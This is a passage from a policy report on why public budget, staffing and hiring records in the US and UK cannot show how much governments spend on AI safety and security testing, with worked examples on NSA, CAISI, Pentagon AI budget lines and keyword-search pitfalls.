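But even a tiny share for safety would matter. If the agencies used 1% of the chips' time to look for dangerous abilities, that would be $90 million worth of computing, more than the whole budget of an "equipped" CAISI. At 0.1%, it would be $9 million. Chips last for several years, so a fair comparison with annual budgets would spread the cost. Over five years, the 1% share comes to $18 million a year, still well above the $1 million or so that a $15 million CAISI would get for computing under IFP's formula. Nobody outside government knows the share, and the agencies may not know it either unless they record what each machine does.

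The shortage also shows how far spending and capacity can diverge. An agency that has money for chips but cannot get them has a larger budget and the same number of machines. Delivery may take months, and the agency then needs buildings with enough electricity and staff with the right clearances, so anyone who measured capacity by spending would record the improvement too early.

An agency can also run more tests without spending more if a supplier gives it credits to use in place of cash for computing. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced up to $1 billion in such credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The total could be lower, and the agencies might use the credits for anything from payroll software to satellite images. Agencies can also get access to models without buying it. NSA has a key role in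 the government's voluntary testing program, and when NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, discussed the program in August, he did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Early access to one powerful model could improve NSA's testing more than several million dollars would, and that access might never appear in a budget.

Officials publicize growth in technology spending when it suits them. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) reports first-year results from the "largest-ever" technology and cybersecurity investment effort across the intelligence agencies. The summary gives no amount. Such a claim is weak evidence because the topline doesn't show how much earlier efforts cost.

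### Britain's Single Intelligence Account

Britain has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The Single Intelligence Account funds the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, and GCHQ. The government publishes the total, about £3.7 billion in 2021–22, but not each agency's share. The defense budget funds Defence Intelligence, the military's own service, so the account is closer to the NIP than to American intelligence spending as a whole.

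A small center would be easier to find there than in the NIP, but still too small to identify from changes in the total. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, $15 million is £11.5 million, or 0.3% of the account, about 15 times its share of the NIP. An ordinary pay settlement or a delayed building project could change the account by 1%, or £37 million, which is more than three times the center's cost.

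Britain's civilian AI institute is larger relative to the country's intelligence budget than its American counterpart. UK AISI's £66 million is equal to 1.8% of the whole intelligence account, while CAISI's $15 million is equal to 0.02% of the NIP. Secret spending on AI safety would therefore have to take up a much larger share of the intelligence budget in Britain than in the United States to far exceed the civilian institute's funding. GCHQ could still be doing substantial work of its own. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises organizations on AI security, and the published total does not show what that costs.

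### Who can see more, and what they may publish

Members of Congress can see far more than the public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the committee put its detailed spending decisions in a classified annex. The annex contains a schedule of amounts that the act incorporates by reference, making it part of the law. The president and the appropriations committees of both chambers receive it, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. The House intelligence committee also gets the classified justification books.

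These readers can't pass on what they learn. The committee wrote that the secrecy of intelligence work prevents it, too, from disclosing details beyond "limited unclassified appropriations". Under Senate rules, the committee can vote for disclosure over the president's objection, with the full Senate deciding, but this procedure is meant for exceptional disputes and is unlikely to reveal the budget of one NSA center.

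Even a senator who reads the annex could learn NSA's total but might have to ask the agency to work out the center's share. The senator would also have to specify a date and a budget stage, because the agencies work on at least four fiscal years' budgets at once, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress can ask for numbers that no one has compiled. The same 2025 bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to estimate the cost of bringing the agencies' secure rooms up to standard. Another provision would cap ODNI's staff in full-time equivalents and count "assignees, detailees, and contractors" toward the cap, all of whom a simple staff count leaves out. A similar provision on AI evaluation would produce a figure within months, although the committee might be the only one to see it.

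Auditors have narrower access. Inspectors general work inside the agencies, including NSA, with clearances and the power to examine records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also has cleared staff, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Both can write classified reports and release public versions with the secret parts removed. A public version could report that a testing program lacked staff or had no way to track its costs, but it would probably omit the number of people and the amount of money. Such a finding might be more useful for measuring safety capacity than a budget figure, because an auditor can judge whether the tests are any good.

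In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies' spending, policies and operations. The prime minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work, which its published reports replace with asterisks. The National Audit Office checks the agencies' accounts. Neither body publishes a figure for AI safety spending, and readers can't tell from the asterisks how large a redacted program is.

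### Would publishing more do harm?

Officials who defend budget secrecy mainly worry that an adversary could combine many individually harmless details into a picture of something secret, an idea that American courts call the mosaic theory. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, released the total intelligence budget for 1997, $26.6 billion, after the Federation of American Scientists sued, and then the total for 1998, $26.7 billion. In 1999 he used a version of the mosaic theory to justify withholding a third year's total. He argued that a series of totals would let foreign governments follow the trend and connect it with other information about new programs, and a court accepted his argument.

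The argument is stronger for a small unit than for a whole budget. Suppose the NSA center's budget were public and tripled in one year. A foreign service that also read NSA's job notices and knew which models had just come out could guess what had alarmed the agency. A low figure would suggest that NSA could not test many models in depth, and a developer or a foreign state might plan around that.

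The 9/11 Commission disagreed. It argued in its 2004 report that the total reveals little about how agencies collect intelligence, and that the public and Congress cannot judge priorities when even broad categories are hidden. It recommended publishing the overall amount and the amount for each agency, while keeping the specifics secret. Congress adopted only the first part, so the government now publishes the total but not the agency amounts, which would be more useful for judging priorities.

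Experience since 2007 supports the Commission on publishing budget totals, the point that Congress tested. ODNI has published nearly two decades of NIP totals, including the falls after 2011 and the steep rises after 2021, and the Pentagon states every year that releasing its own total is safe. No official has publicly identified an operation that the published totals damaged. After a House committee printed intelligence budget totals by mistake in 1994, the government still chose to release such totals three years later. Any harm could also be secret, but officials who had seen serious damage would have had good reason to ask for the waiver or stop publishing the MIP figure.

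Topline budget figures are safe to publish largely because they reveal so little, so their record doesn't show that publishing the budget of a single NSA center would also be safe. The 2013 leak revealed agency totals, but alongside so many other secrets that outsiders can't separate the effect of the budget figures from the rest.

The government could disclose more than the $73.3 billion total without revealing the budget of a single center. It could publish one amount for AI evaluation across all the intelligence agencies, in wide bands such as under $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and over $100 million. This would show whether the hidden effort is smaller than CAISI, comparable or many times larger, without identifying an agency, a model or a sudden change within a band. ODNI already publishes some sensitive statistics, including an annual count of how often the intelligence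 agencies use certain surveillance powers. The 2025 Senate bill also offers a model for dividing reporting between secret and public documents. It would require annual reports to Congress on the personal data that agencies buy, and a public report every two years on their policies.

Publishing a band would still require someone to decide what counts toward it. The $9 billion purchase alone would put the agencies in the top band if they counted every chip that might one day run a safety test, but they might land in the lowest band if they counted only people who test models full time.

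## How much published defense AI spending goes to safety or security?

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much published defense AI spending goes to safety or security, and the published totals don't show it. The part of the fiscal 2027 request titled "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" comes to $102.5 billion, about 6,800 times CAISI's $15 million. None of its six budget lines has a title that mentions AI safety, AI security or red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Those lines or other parts of the defense budget may include such work, but finding it means reading the request one program at a time.

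### What the headline totals contain

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. That money pays for airframes, engines and cameras as well as the software that steers them, and the total doesn't separate hardware from software.

The 2027 request is far larger. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. About $1 billion is in the regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the other $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion to buy drones, $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5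 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. Only "collaborative autonomy" has a name that suggests it is mainly about software.

The request for computing is easy to underestimate because it is split across three budget lines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes the best-labeled one, a new $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", meaning computing that the government mostly owns and controls itself. For the same program, the Department of War also requested $12.3 billion in operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, and $29.5 billion for equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The three lines total $46 billion.

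### What Congress has enacted

Almost none of this money is available yet, because all $102.5 billion depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill that includes these programs. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, outside the regular annual appropriations.

Congress hasn't finished the regular defense budget for 2027 either. House appropriators released a $1 trillion bill in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate version would provide nearly $1.1 trillion and move nearly $69 billion of the requested reconciliation money into the regular budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). That is about a fifth of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation for all purposes, and $9.4 billion of the $69 billion would go to the Golden Dome missile defense program. The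 committee explained that the military can't make lasting progress through "one-time infusions of cash alone".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend stopgap funding to March 19, 2027. It would provide full-year funding only for the legislative branch and for military construction, veterans and related agencies. A stopgap law generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs, and Defence Blog found no money for the sovereign infrastructure line in 2025 or 2026, so an extension would probably leave that line unfunded.

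DAWG's $54.6 billion request is therefore not directly comparable with CAISI's $10 million appropriation. The comparable figure is the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026, and the request is 242 times that amount. Even if Congress grants the full request, the group may not spend it in 2027. Jules Hurst, the official acting as Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that one reason for using reconciliation was more flexibility about when to obligate the money, Breaking Defense reported.

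### How to read a budget line

The Pentagon's request is a set of long tables, backed by public justification books. One line in the Department of War's reconciliation table shows how the two fit together. It lists a program called "Additional Resources for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Pace Setting Projects" as research and development under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, at the "system development and demonstration" stage. The line also gives a code, 0604133D8Z, a second title, "Alpha-1 Development Activities", and an amount of 500,000, which means $500 million because the table is in thousands of dollars.

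The most useful part is the code, which identifies a program element, the unit in which the Pentagon budgets for research. The code usually stays the same when the program element is renamed. Under that code, the justification book describes each project and gives its recent results, its plans, and its funding for the previous, current and requested years. A reader should check whether each amount is requested or enacted, and whether it comes from the regular budget or from reconciliation.

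"AI testing" in a budget line can mean testing whether an AI system is safe, or using AI to test something else, such as a missile. Only the project description can show which one the line funds, and some descriptions are too short to make this clear.

### Four requests, sorted

The table sorts the reconciliation requests by what each appears to fund: AI use, AI infrastructure, AI security, or testing and assurance (gathering evidence that a system works as intended).

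| Request for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance (DAWG) | $53.6 billion | AI use | How much pays for AI, and how much for aircraft and drone defenses |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | AI infrastructure | Whether any of the computers will run safety tests |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Unknown | The details are classified |
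| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI use | Whether the projects' budgets include testing |

No request is mainly for security or testing, but the larger amounts probably include some money for both. A military data center needs guards, encryption and login controls. These count as AI security if the center stores AI models, but the request doesn't list their cost separately. Developers of autonomous drones also have to test them, but the Department of War doesn't say how much of DAWG's budget is for testing or what testers would look for.

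Congress has funded at least one line that mentions both AI and testing. The reconciliation act of July 2025 provided $124 million to improve the "artificial intelligence capabilities" of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. The phrase could cover equipment for testing AI systems, or AI tools for testing ordinary weapons. Counting all $124 million as safety work could therefore overstate the American total by more than eight times CAISI's budget.

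A clearer case is SABER, a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find out how they fail, which is both AI security and testing work. DARPA budgets for programs like this inside broader program elements, so a search of line titles would miss it. NSA's unclassified "Information Systems Security Program" poses the opposite problem, because its title includes "security" but not "AI".

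### Why a "safety share" doesn't work

The published budget has few labeled lines, and nothing in it supports one estimate of safety's share of AI spending over another. Multiplying total AI spending by an assumed percentage would therefore only restate the assumption in dollars. On $102.5 billion, a share of 1% would be about $1 billion, enough for 68 centers the size of CAISI. A share of 0.1% would pay for seven, and 0.01% for two-thirds of one.

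Applying another agency's percentage to the Pentagon is also unreliable. CAISI's $10 million is 18% of NIST's AI appropriation. The same share of the Pentagon's request would be over $18 billion a year, more than 200 times UK AISI's budget. NIST is a measurement agency and doesn't buy drones, so its mix of spending can't be used to estimate the Pentagon's.

Using a fixed share to estimate safety spending also assumes that safety work grows at the same rate as the rest of the budget. If 1% of DAWG's budget went to safety, safety spending would rise from $2.3 million in 2026 to $546 million in 2027. But most of the increase is for hardware and defenses, and checking a drone's software costs about the same whether the Pentagon buys a thousand drones or ten thousand. Conversely, a department might start testing its models much more thoroughly with little change in its total budget.

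An analyst could estimate the share with a method auditors sometimes use for large accounts, which is to pick individual dollars at random and find out what each one paid for. If the analyst picked 200 dollars from the $102.5 billion and none had gone to safety, a standard rule of thumb would put the share below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Safety spending could still be as high as about $1.5 billion. Lowering that limit to CAISI's $15 million would take about 20,500 picks, none of which went to safety.

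In practice the method would fail sooner, because about five of the first 200 sampled dollars would come from AI-Enabled Deterrence, where the analyst couldn't tell what they bought because the details are classified. As long as those details stay secret, sampling public documents can't lower the ceiling below $2.4 billion. Adding up spending on individual programs that clearly test or protect AI is better, provided the analyst presents the total as a minimum.

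### The 2022 audit of the Pentagon's own count

The Pentagon has struggled to total its AI work even with full access to its records. In 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the lead office for military AI, sent Congress a first inventory of the department's AI activities. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that the inventory left out classified activities. Officials said later phases would include them.

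The department's AI budget requests, $841 million for fiscal 2021 and $874 million for fiscal 2022, were also incomplete. A center official told the auditors that they included the center's operating budget and some other investments, but not everything the department spent on AI. None of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources needed, and four didn't cover resources at all.

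Outsiders couldn't check how the center had built the inventory. GAO wrote a restricted version of its report in February 2022. The public version, released in March, omits the method and the plans for the next phases because the department considered them sensitive. It discloses that the count was incomplete, but not which search terms, definitions or surveys produced it.

GAO made seven recommendations. The department agreed with all of them, and GAO has since closed six as implemented. In one of the six, GAO asked for a plan, with milestones, for completing the inventory and its budget data. The department supplied that plan after an October 2023 presidential order led the White House budget office to ask how the department would track AI investments. GAO closed the recommendation on the basis of the plan, so the closure does not show that the department has since produced a full inventory,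 including classified programs.

The seventh recommendation, on who is responsible for what when parts of the department collaborate on AI, is still marked open. The department issued a charter for its chief AI office in November 2024 but had not published the more detailed directive by August 2025, when it reorganized the office. Unclear responsibilities make double counting more likely, because two offices can each report the same joint project. A later GAO audit found that the department also had difficulty identifying its AI workforce.

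### Counting by keyword

Analysts without access to internal records often search budget documents for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "autonomous" and add up the amounts attached to the matches. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat each year, but it counts some items that have nothing to do with AI and misses some AI programs.

Program titles in the Department of War's reconciliation table attach the term "AI" to $48.9 billion for computing infrastructure, AI-Enabled Deterrence and the Pace Setting Projects. Searching the more detailed budget line titles for "AI" would find only one line, worth $4.2 billion, or just under 9% of that total. The $29.5 billion for computing equipment is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD", which also includes $1 billion for an investment fund, and AI-Enabled Deterrence appears as "Multi-Domain Joint Operations".

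The same search could pick up $576 million for "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability", because its abbreviation is AI2. That false positive is 38 times CAISI's budget. A search that ignores capitalization would also match "aircraft", "repair" and "maintenance".

Searching for more terms captures more programs but can change the total drastically. Including "autonomous" adds DAWG and raises the total from $4.2 billion to $57.8 billion. Terms for safety work are less reliable because they also match unrelated spending. "Test and evaluation" is part of the name of the Pentagon's research accounts, one of which holds $100.5 billion of the reconciliation request. A search for "security" would return $1.7 million for building repairs at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency.

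If an analyst reads a sample of lines by hand, it is possible to correct for both mistakes:

corrected total = keyword total × share of matches that are right ÷ detection rate

For the search of line titles, that gives $4.78 billion × 88% ÷ 8.6%, or about $48.9 billion. This correction is possible because the detection rate can be calculated from the fuller program titles in the same table, but nobody outside the government can calculate that rate for classified programs.

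In 2021, Stanford University's AI Index compared two figures for military AI research in the fiscal 2021 budget request. A keyword search found more than $5 billion, while the Defense Department's own figure was $841 million. The Index warned that the keyword total could include a drone's hardware along with its software, and GAO later confirmed that the official figure was too low. Neither figure was a reliable total or designed to measure safety, and they differed by a factor of about six for a single year of unclassified spending.

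### The switch to "Super Intelligence"

Keyword counts are most useful for tracking trends, since a method that misses half the money every year can still show growth if agencies keep using the same words. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws.

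The order applies to new documents. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "artificial intelligence" unless an agency changes it, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Laws also keep the old term. The new term covers the same technology because the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" would therefore show a fall in late 2026 even if agencies did the same work.

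Agencies have not switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" all at once. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduced a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement used the new term, but half of the 12 research projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Some of the old usage will last for years because nobody has to rewrite contracts signed in 2025.

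The Pentagon's main AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. It has a new website, but its programs and requests for proposals continued, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI and the NSA center also have new names. Someone searching only for the old names could wrongly conclude that three important offices closed within a few weeks of one another.

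A new website can also cause data loss if older pages disappear or officials publish less. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the Pentagon to share as much about the renamed office as its predecessor had shared. Analysts who rely on such pages should save dated copies.

The abbreviation also creates false positives. At NIST, "SI" normally means the International System of Units. In intelligence agencies' classification markings, it means "special intelligence", which comes from intercepted communications. AI researchers also use "superintelligence" in an older sense, for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Searches should therefore use the full phrase "Super Intelligence" and count "SI" only in documents that also spell it out.

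To join old and new data, an analyst should search for both terms in every year, including the years before the order, and count each document or budget line once even if it contains both. Suppose an agency publishes 200 relevant documents a year. After the order, 60 use only the old term, 100 use only the new one and 40 use both. The old term alone would find 100 documents and suggest that the work had halved. Adding the results of two separate searches would give 240 and suggest growth. Counting each document once gives the correct total:

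100 with the old term + 140 with the new term − 40 with both = 200

If a program element drops out of the keyword count but keeps its budget code and funding, probably only the wording has changed. Offices can be tracked with a dated list of former names, as long as it separates renamings from mergers. The Super Intelligence Office is the 2022 office under a new name. That office succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center but also took on data and digital work, so its budget was larger partly because its remit was wider.

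The two terms may come to mean different things. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to references to AI in existing laws. Giella reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said Congress will use the new term only for models near or above a very high level of ability. If the government adopts a definition that narrow, a program for routine translation software would count as AI but not as SI. From the date of adoption, analysts should start a new series for SI and keep a separate one for AI.

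## Can hiring notices and workforce records replace a staff count?

Hiring notices and workforce records can't replace a staff count, though they show what kinds of people an agency wants and roughly when it is recruiting. The government itself has no staff count for much of the US military's AI work. In December 2023, GAO reported that the Defense Department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO interviewed officials from six organizations, including NSA, which is part of the department.

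### Why the Pentagon has no number

The Pentagon usually counts a workforce by defining who belongs to it, attaching a code to each matching job in the personnel databases, and then searching for that code. By August 2023 the department had approved five AI "work roles", each with a three-digit code, but GAO found that the department still had to load the codes into the databases. It also had to decide which tasks and skills were essential to each role, set qualifications and update its guidance. Its chief AI office had not assigned this work to anyone or set a timeline for it.

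The finished count could be unusually useful for measuring safety work, because one of the five roles covers testing and evaluating AI and another covers AI risk and ethics. In August 2024 the department said it would code the roles by September 2026 but needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update. GAO lists two of its three recommendations as open and the third, on making the department's workforce plans consistent, as partially addressed. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

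Federal job categories don't show how many employees work on AI. A 2020 law required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which defines those categories, to create one for AI or update an existing one. OPM found that people in many occupations do AI work and decided to issue guidance instead. In a Pentagon survey, 93 civilians said they did AI work. About a quarter of them were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve planning and logistics, and others were computer scientists or meteorologists. A count of computer scientists would leave out the meteorologists and include many people who never work on AI.

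In a Georgetown University study, *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) argued that the armed services already employed more AI talent than their leaders realized. They interviewed 31 people and analyzed personnel data for 12 civilian occupations likely to include AI specialists. Each service had its own way of finding these specialists, from word of mouth to software that scanned personnel files for digital skills. The researchers found no comparable public data on uniformed staff.

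The study is better evidence that the talent exists than of how much there is. It counted people who could do AI work with little extra training, such as electrical engineers, as technical talent, and it included managers and buyers in the AI workforce. It did not cover NSA, but it shows how a staff count can go uncompiled, because the people it calls "hidden" are ones the services never labeled.

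### Which records exist, and whom they omit

| Record | What it can show | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| USAJOBS, the US government's jobs site | Duties, skills, pay, clearance | Contractors, and jobs filled without a public notice |
| OPM's personnel statistics | Civilian staff by agency and occupation | Uniformed staff, contractors, NSA, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies |
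| US intelligence agencies' recruitment sites | Skills in demand, some unit names | How many people the agencies hired |
| Professional profiles, such as LinkedIn | Past employers, moves between jobs | People who leave their employer or duties off |
| Civil Service Jobs, the British government's site | Duties, pay, often the number of posts | Most jobs at GCHQ, which has its own recruitment site |
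| British departments' monthly workforce figures | Employees and contractors by department | Individual teams such as UK AISI, and the intelligence agencies |

NSA's jobs are in the "excepted service", outside the normal civil service hiring rules, so the agency generally doesn't have to advertise them on USAJOBS. It often advertises there anyway because it needs applicants. NSA's recruiters therefore choose which openings outsiders can see, and they may advertise heavily for scarce skills while filling other jobs without any notice.

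Professional profiles are also biased toward civilian staff. Someone who tests AI models at a civilian institute has good reason to put that in a profile, while NSA staff often list only "Department of Defense". A comparison based on profiles would make the civilian side look larger even if both sides had equal staff.

Britain's records are better for UK AISI than for GCHQ. UK AISI's hiring notices often give the number of posts, although the monthly workforce figures cover the whole department it belongs to. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has published GCHQ's total staff, which is in the thousands, but not the number who work on AI.

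### What three notices reveal

The three notices below come from USAJOBS. TS/SCI is a top-secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence.

| | CAISI, agent security | CAISI, cyber | NSA, mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Building AI evaluation software, attacking AI models, or finding security flaws | Finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them | AI security, AI agents, advanced mathematics |
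| Level | ZP-IV or ZP-V | ZP-IV or ZP-V | Senior or expert |
| Pay | $121,785–$197,200 | — | $132,751–$197,200 |
| Clearance | None listed | Current TS/SCI | Background investigation and polygraph |

ZP-IV and ZP-V are grades on NIST's own pay scale. ZP-IV requires at least a year's experience at the level of GS-12 on the standard 15-grade federal scale, so both grades are for experienced people. The pay and dates for the agent security job come from a copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), which was open from February 3 to February 23.

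The agent security job combines safety and security work. NIST wanted people to study both attacks, such as an outsider hijacking an AI agent, and "specification gaming", in which a system follows the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Classifying the job by its title or a keyword search would count all of it as security.

The cyber notice is more surprising, because CAISI's public task list describes its national security evaluations as unclassified. NIST wanted staff with "immediate access to classified intelligence" who could relate test results to real attackers' methods. CAISI therefore does some work that depends on secret information, even if the tests themselves are unclassified. The requirement also limits applicants to people with a current clearance, who mostly work or recently worked for the government, the military or their contractors, so CAISI may be hiring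 staff away from other agencies.

NSA used one notice to recruit for both its AI Security Center and an office that does mathematical research on machine learning, so all, some or none of the people hired could have gone to the center. The notice is undated, but it lists the same top salary as NIST's February 2026 notice and uses the center's old name, so it probably dates from 2026, before the center's name changed in the autumn.

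Advertised salaries are limited evidence of demand for staff. CAISI and NSA offer the same maximum because of a federal pay cap. NIST (2025) advertised for a CAISI research scientist in December at $120,579 to $195,200, and both ends of the range were 1% higher in the February notice. The range for NSA's machine learning mathematicians also rose 1% between August 2025 and the later notice. Both increases were the general federal pay rise for 2026, so they don't show that either body was competing harder for staff.

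Other NSA notices are even harder to connect with safety. NSA's *AI Engineer* (2026), advertised for five days in February, covers grades 7 to 15. New hires might go to any "mission office" or join a three-year program that rotates them through several. Another notice, for computer scientists, lists artificial intelligence among nine NSA research fields. A keyword count would include both notices in full, although neither shows that anyone would test or protect an AI system.

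### From hires to staff

Notices can at best measure a flow, the number of people joining in a period. Capacity depends on the stock, the number working there at one time. If a unit's size is stable, with as many people leaving as arriving, the two have a simple relationship:

staff = hires per year × average years of stay

A unit that hires 10 people a year and keeps them for an average of four years has 40 people. It would have 20 if they stayed for two years on average and 70 if they stayed for seven. Outsiders rarely know the average stay. NIST can extend its agent security appointments for up to four years without a new competition, which suggests an upper limit on how long some CAISI staff stay, but not an average.

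The length of stay also has to be the time spent in the unit, not in the agency as a whole. An engineer on NSA's rotation program might remain with the agency for 20 years but spend only six months in its AI center.

A new unit doesn't fit the formula until it has existed for about as long as staff typically stay. If a center opened empty, hired 10 people a year and lost nobody, it would have 15 staff after 18 months, not the 40 the formula gives. If it opened with 30 people from other offices, it would have 45.

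CAISI offers a rough check on the method because its approximate size is known from its budget. The check uses four CAISI notices, three for the research scientist, agent security and cyber jobs already mentioned, and a fourth, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), posted on the same day as the agent security job. If these were a full year's recruitment, each notice produced one to three hires, and staff stayed two to four years on average, CAISI would have between 8 and 48 people. The budget-based range of 23 to 36 is much narrower, so the notices add nothing to it. The NSA center has no public budget to use instead, and its notices are less clear about which unit gets the staff.

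### How the calculation goes wrong

The agent security notice includes the sentence "Additional selections may be made through this vacancy", and NIST may also pass applications to its other managers, so one notice could lead to no hires or five. Federal notices often give the number of openings only as "few" or "many".

Several hiring notices can refer to the same job. NSA's *ARM* (2025) is an August 2025 notice for mathematicians in machine learning security, worded much like the agency's later one. The agency may have wanted more people, or it may have failed to fill the jobs the first time. Commercial websites also copy federal notices, so a careless web search can count the same notice several times. Analysts can use vacancy numbers to remove copies, but a job advertised again can get a new number.

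The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A count of authorized positions would therefore overstate its staff more than threefold. If the office kept advertising the seven empty positions, it would also produce more hiring notices than a fully staffed office of the same size. For jobs that require a security clearance, a recruit may also wait months after accepting an offer for the security checks to finish.

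Hiring notices don't reliably show whether the government has gained staff, because agencies also fill jobs by transfer. NSA formed its AI center from existing work, so the center's first staff need not have appeared in any notice. In September 2026 Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, chose Ronzelle Green as its chief AI officer. Green had been head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). Green replaced a brigadier general, so Cyber Command filled an existing post and the government as a whole gained nobody. NSA also restricted a USAJOBS notice to people who had already worked for an intelligence agency, which could bring back people who had left the government or move staff from one agency to another.

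A count of an agency's employees leaves out contractors and guest researchers. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, advertised near NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade for an engineer to work on attacks against AI. The job required a top-secret clearance with a polygraph and paid up to $217,500, about 10% above the federal maximum. Precision Solutions' *AI Researcher* advertised a job at Fort Meade with an unnamed client that required an NSA clearance. Neither person would be on NSA's payroll, but both might do the same work as its employees. CAISI also planned to bring in experts as guest researchers and through nonprofits, in addition to hiring them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

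The assumption of a steady workforce failed across the Pentagon in 2025. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's civilian workforce fell 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. The department had frozen hiring and run a deferred resignation program, which let employees who agreed to leave stop working months before their pay ended. Some people on the payroll were therefore contributing nothing to capacity.

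A unit of 40 that shrank at the same rate during a hiring freeze would have about 36 people left, but the formula would put it at zero because it hired no one. If the unit then hired 15 people in a year to recover, the formula would give 60, when it had at most 51. So hiring notices are least reliable just after a disruption, when outsiders are most likely to want them.

Retirements could cause a similar swing. Paul Nakasone, who led NSA until 2024, said in October 2026 that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). If they all did, a typical unit of 40 would have to hire five or six people to stay the same size.

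### NSA's five mission centers

A unit can also grow or shrink on paper even when nobody joins or leaves the agency. In September 2026, General Joshua Rudd, NSA's director, gave the agency 30 days to begin replacing its directorates with five mission centers for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, expected the changes to start in October. A former official told Matishak that the centers should be fully operational by January.

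The NSA is moving existing groups into its new structure. Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking team, is to come under the global intelligence center, according to *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026), which relayed a Washington Post report. The hackers could keep the same desks and targets, yet an outsider comparing organization charts would see one part of the agency shrink and another appear.

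NSA could plausibly put the AI security center in either its AI or its cybersecurity mission center. The security center's web page now has its new name but still places it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose own future was unclear in September. Suppose the security center has 40 people and another 160 engineers build AI tools for analyzing intercepted messages. If NSA puts them all in the AI mission center, outsiders will see an AI unit of 200. If the 40 stay with cybersecurity, outsiders will see an AI unit of 160 that includes none of them, even though their work is the same.

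Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) reported on November 2 that the NSA is recruiting while it reorganizes. One former official told the Post that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". New recruits, returning staff and people moved from other offices may all join a unit in the same few months, and a later staff total would not show how many came from each group.

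Waiting for NSA's structure to settle may not help. The previous large reorganization began about a decade ago and was supposed to take two years, but a former official told the Post that it was still unfinished. NSA abandoned another plan that it began around the start of the second Trump administration. The same former official said Rudd intends to make "reversible decisions" this time, so some units may move twice.

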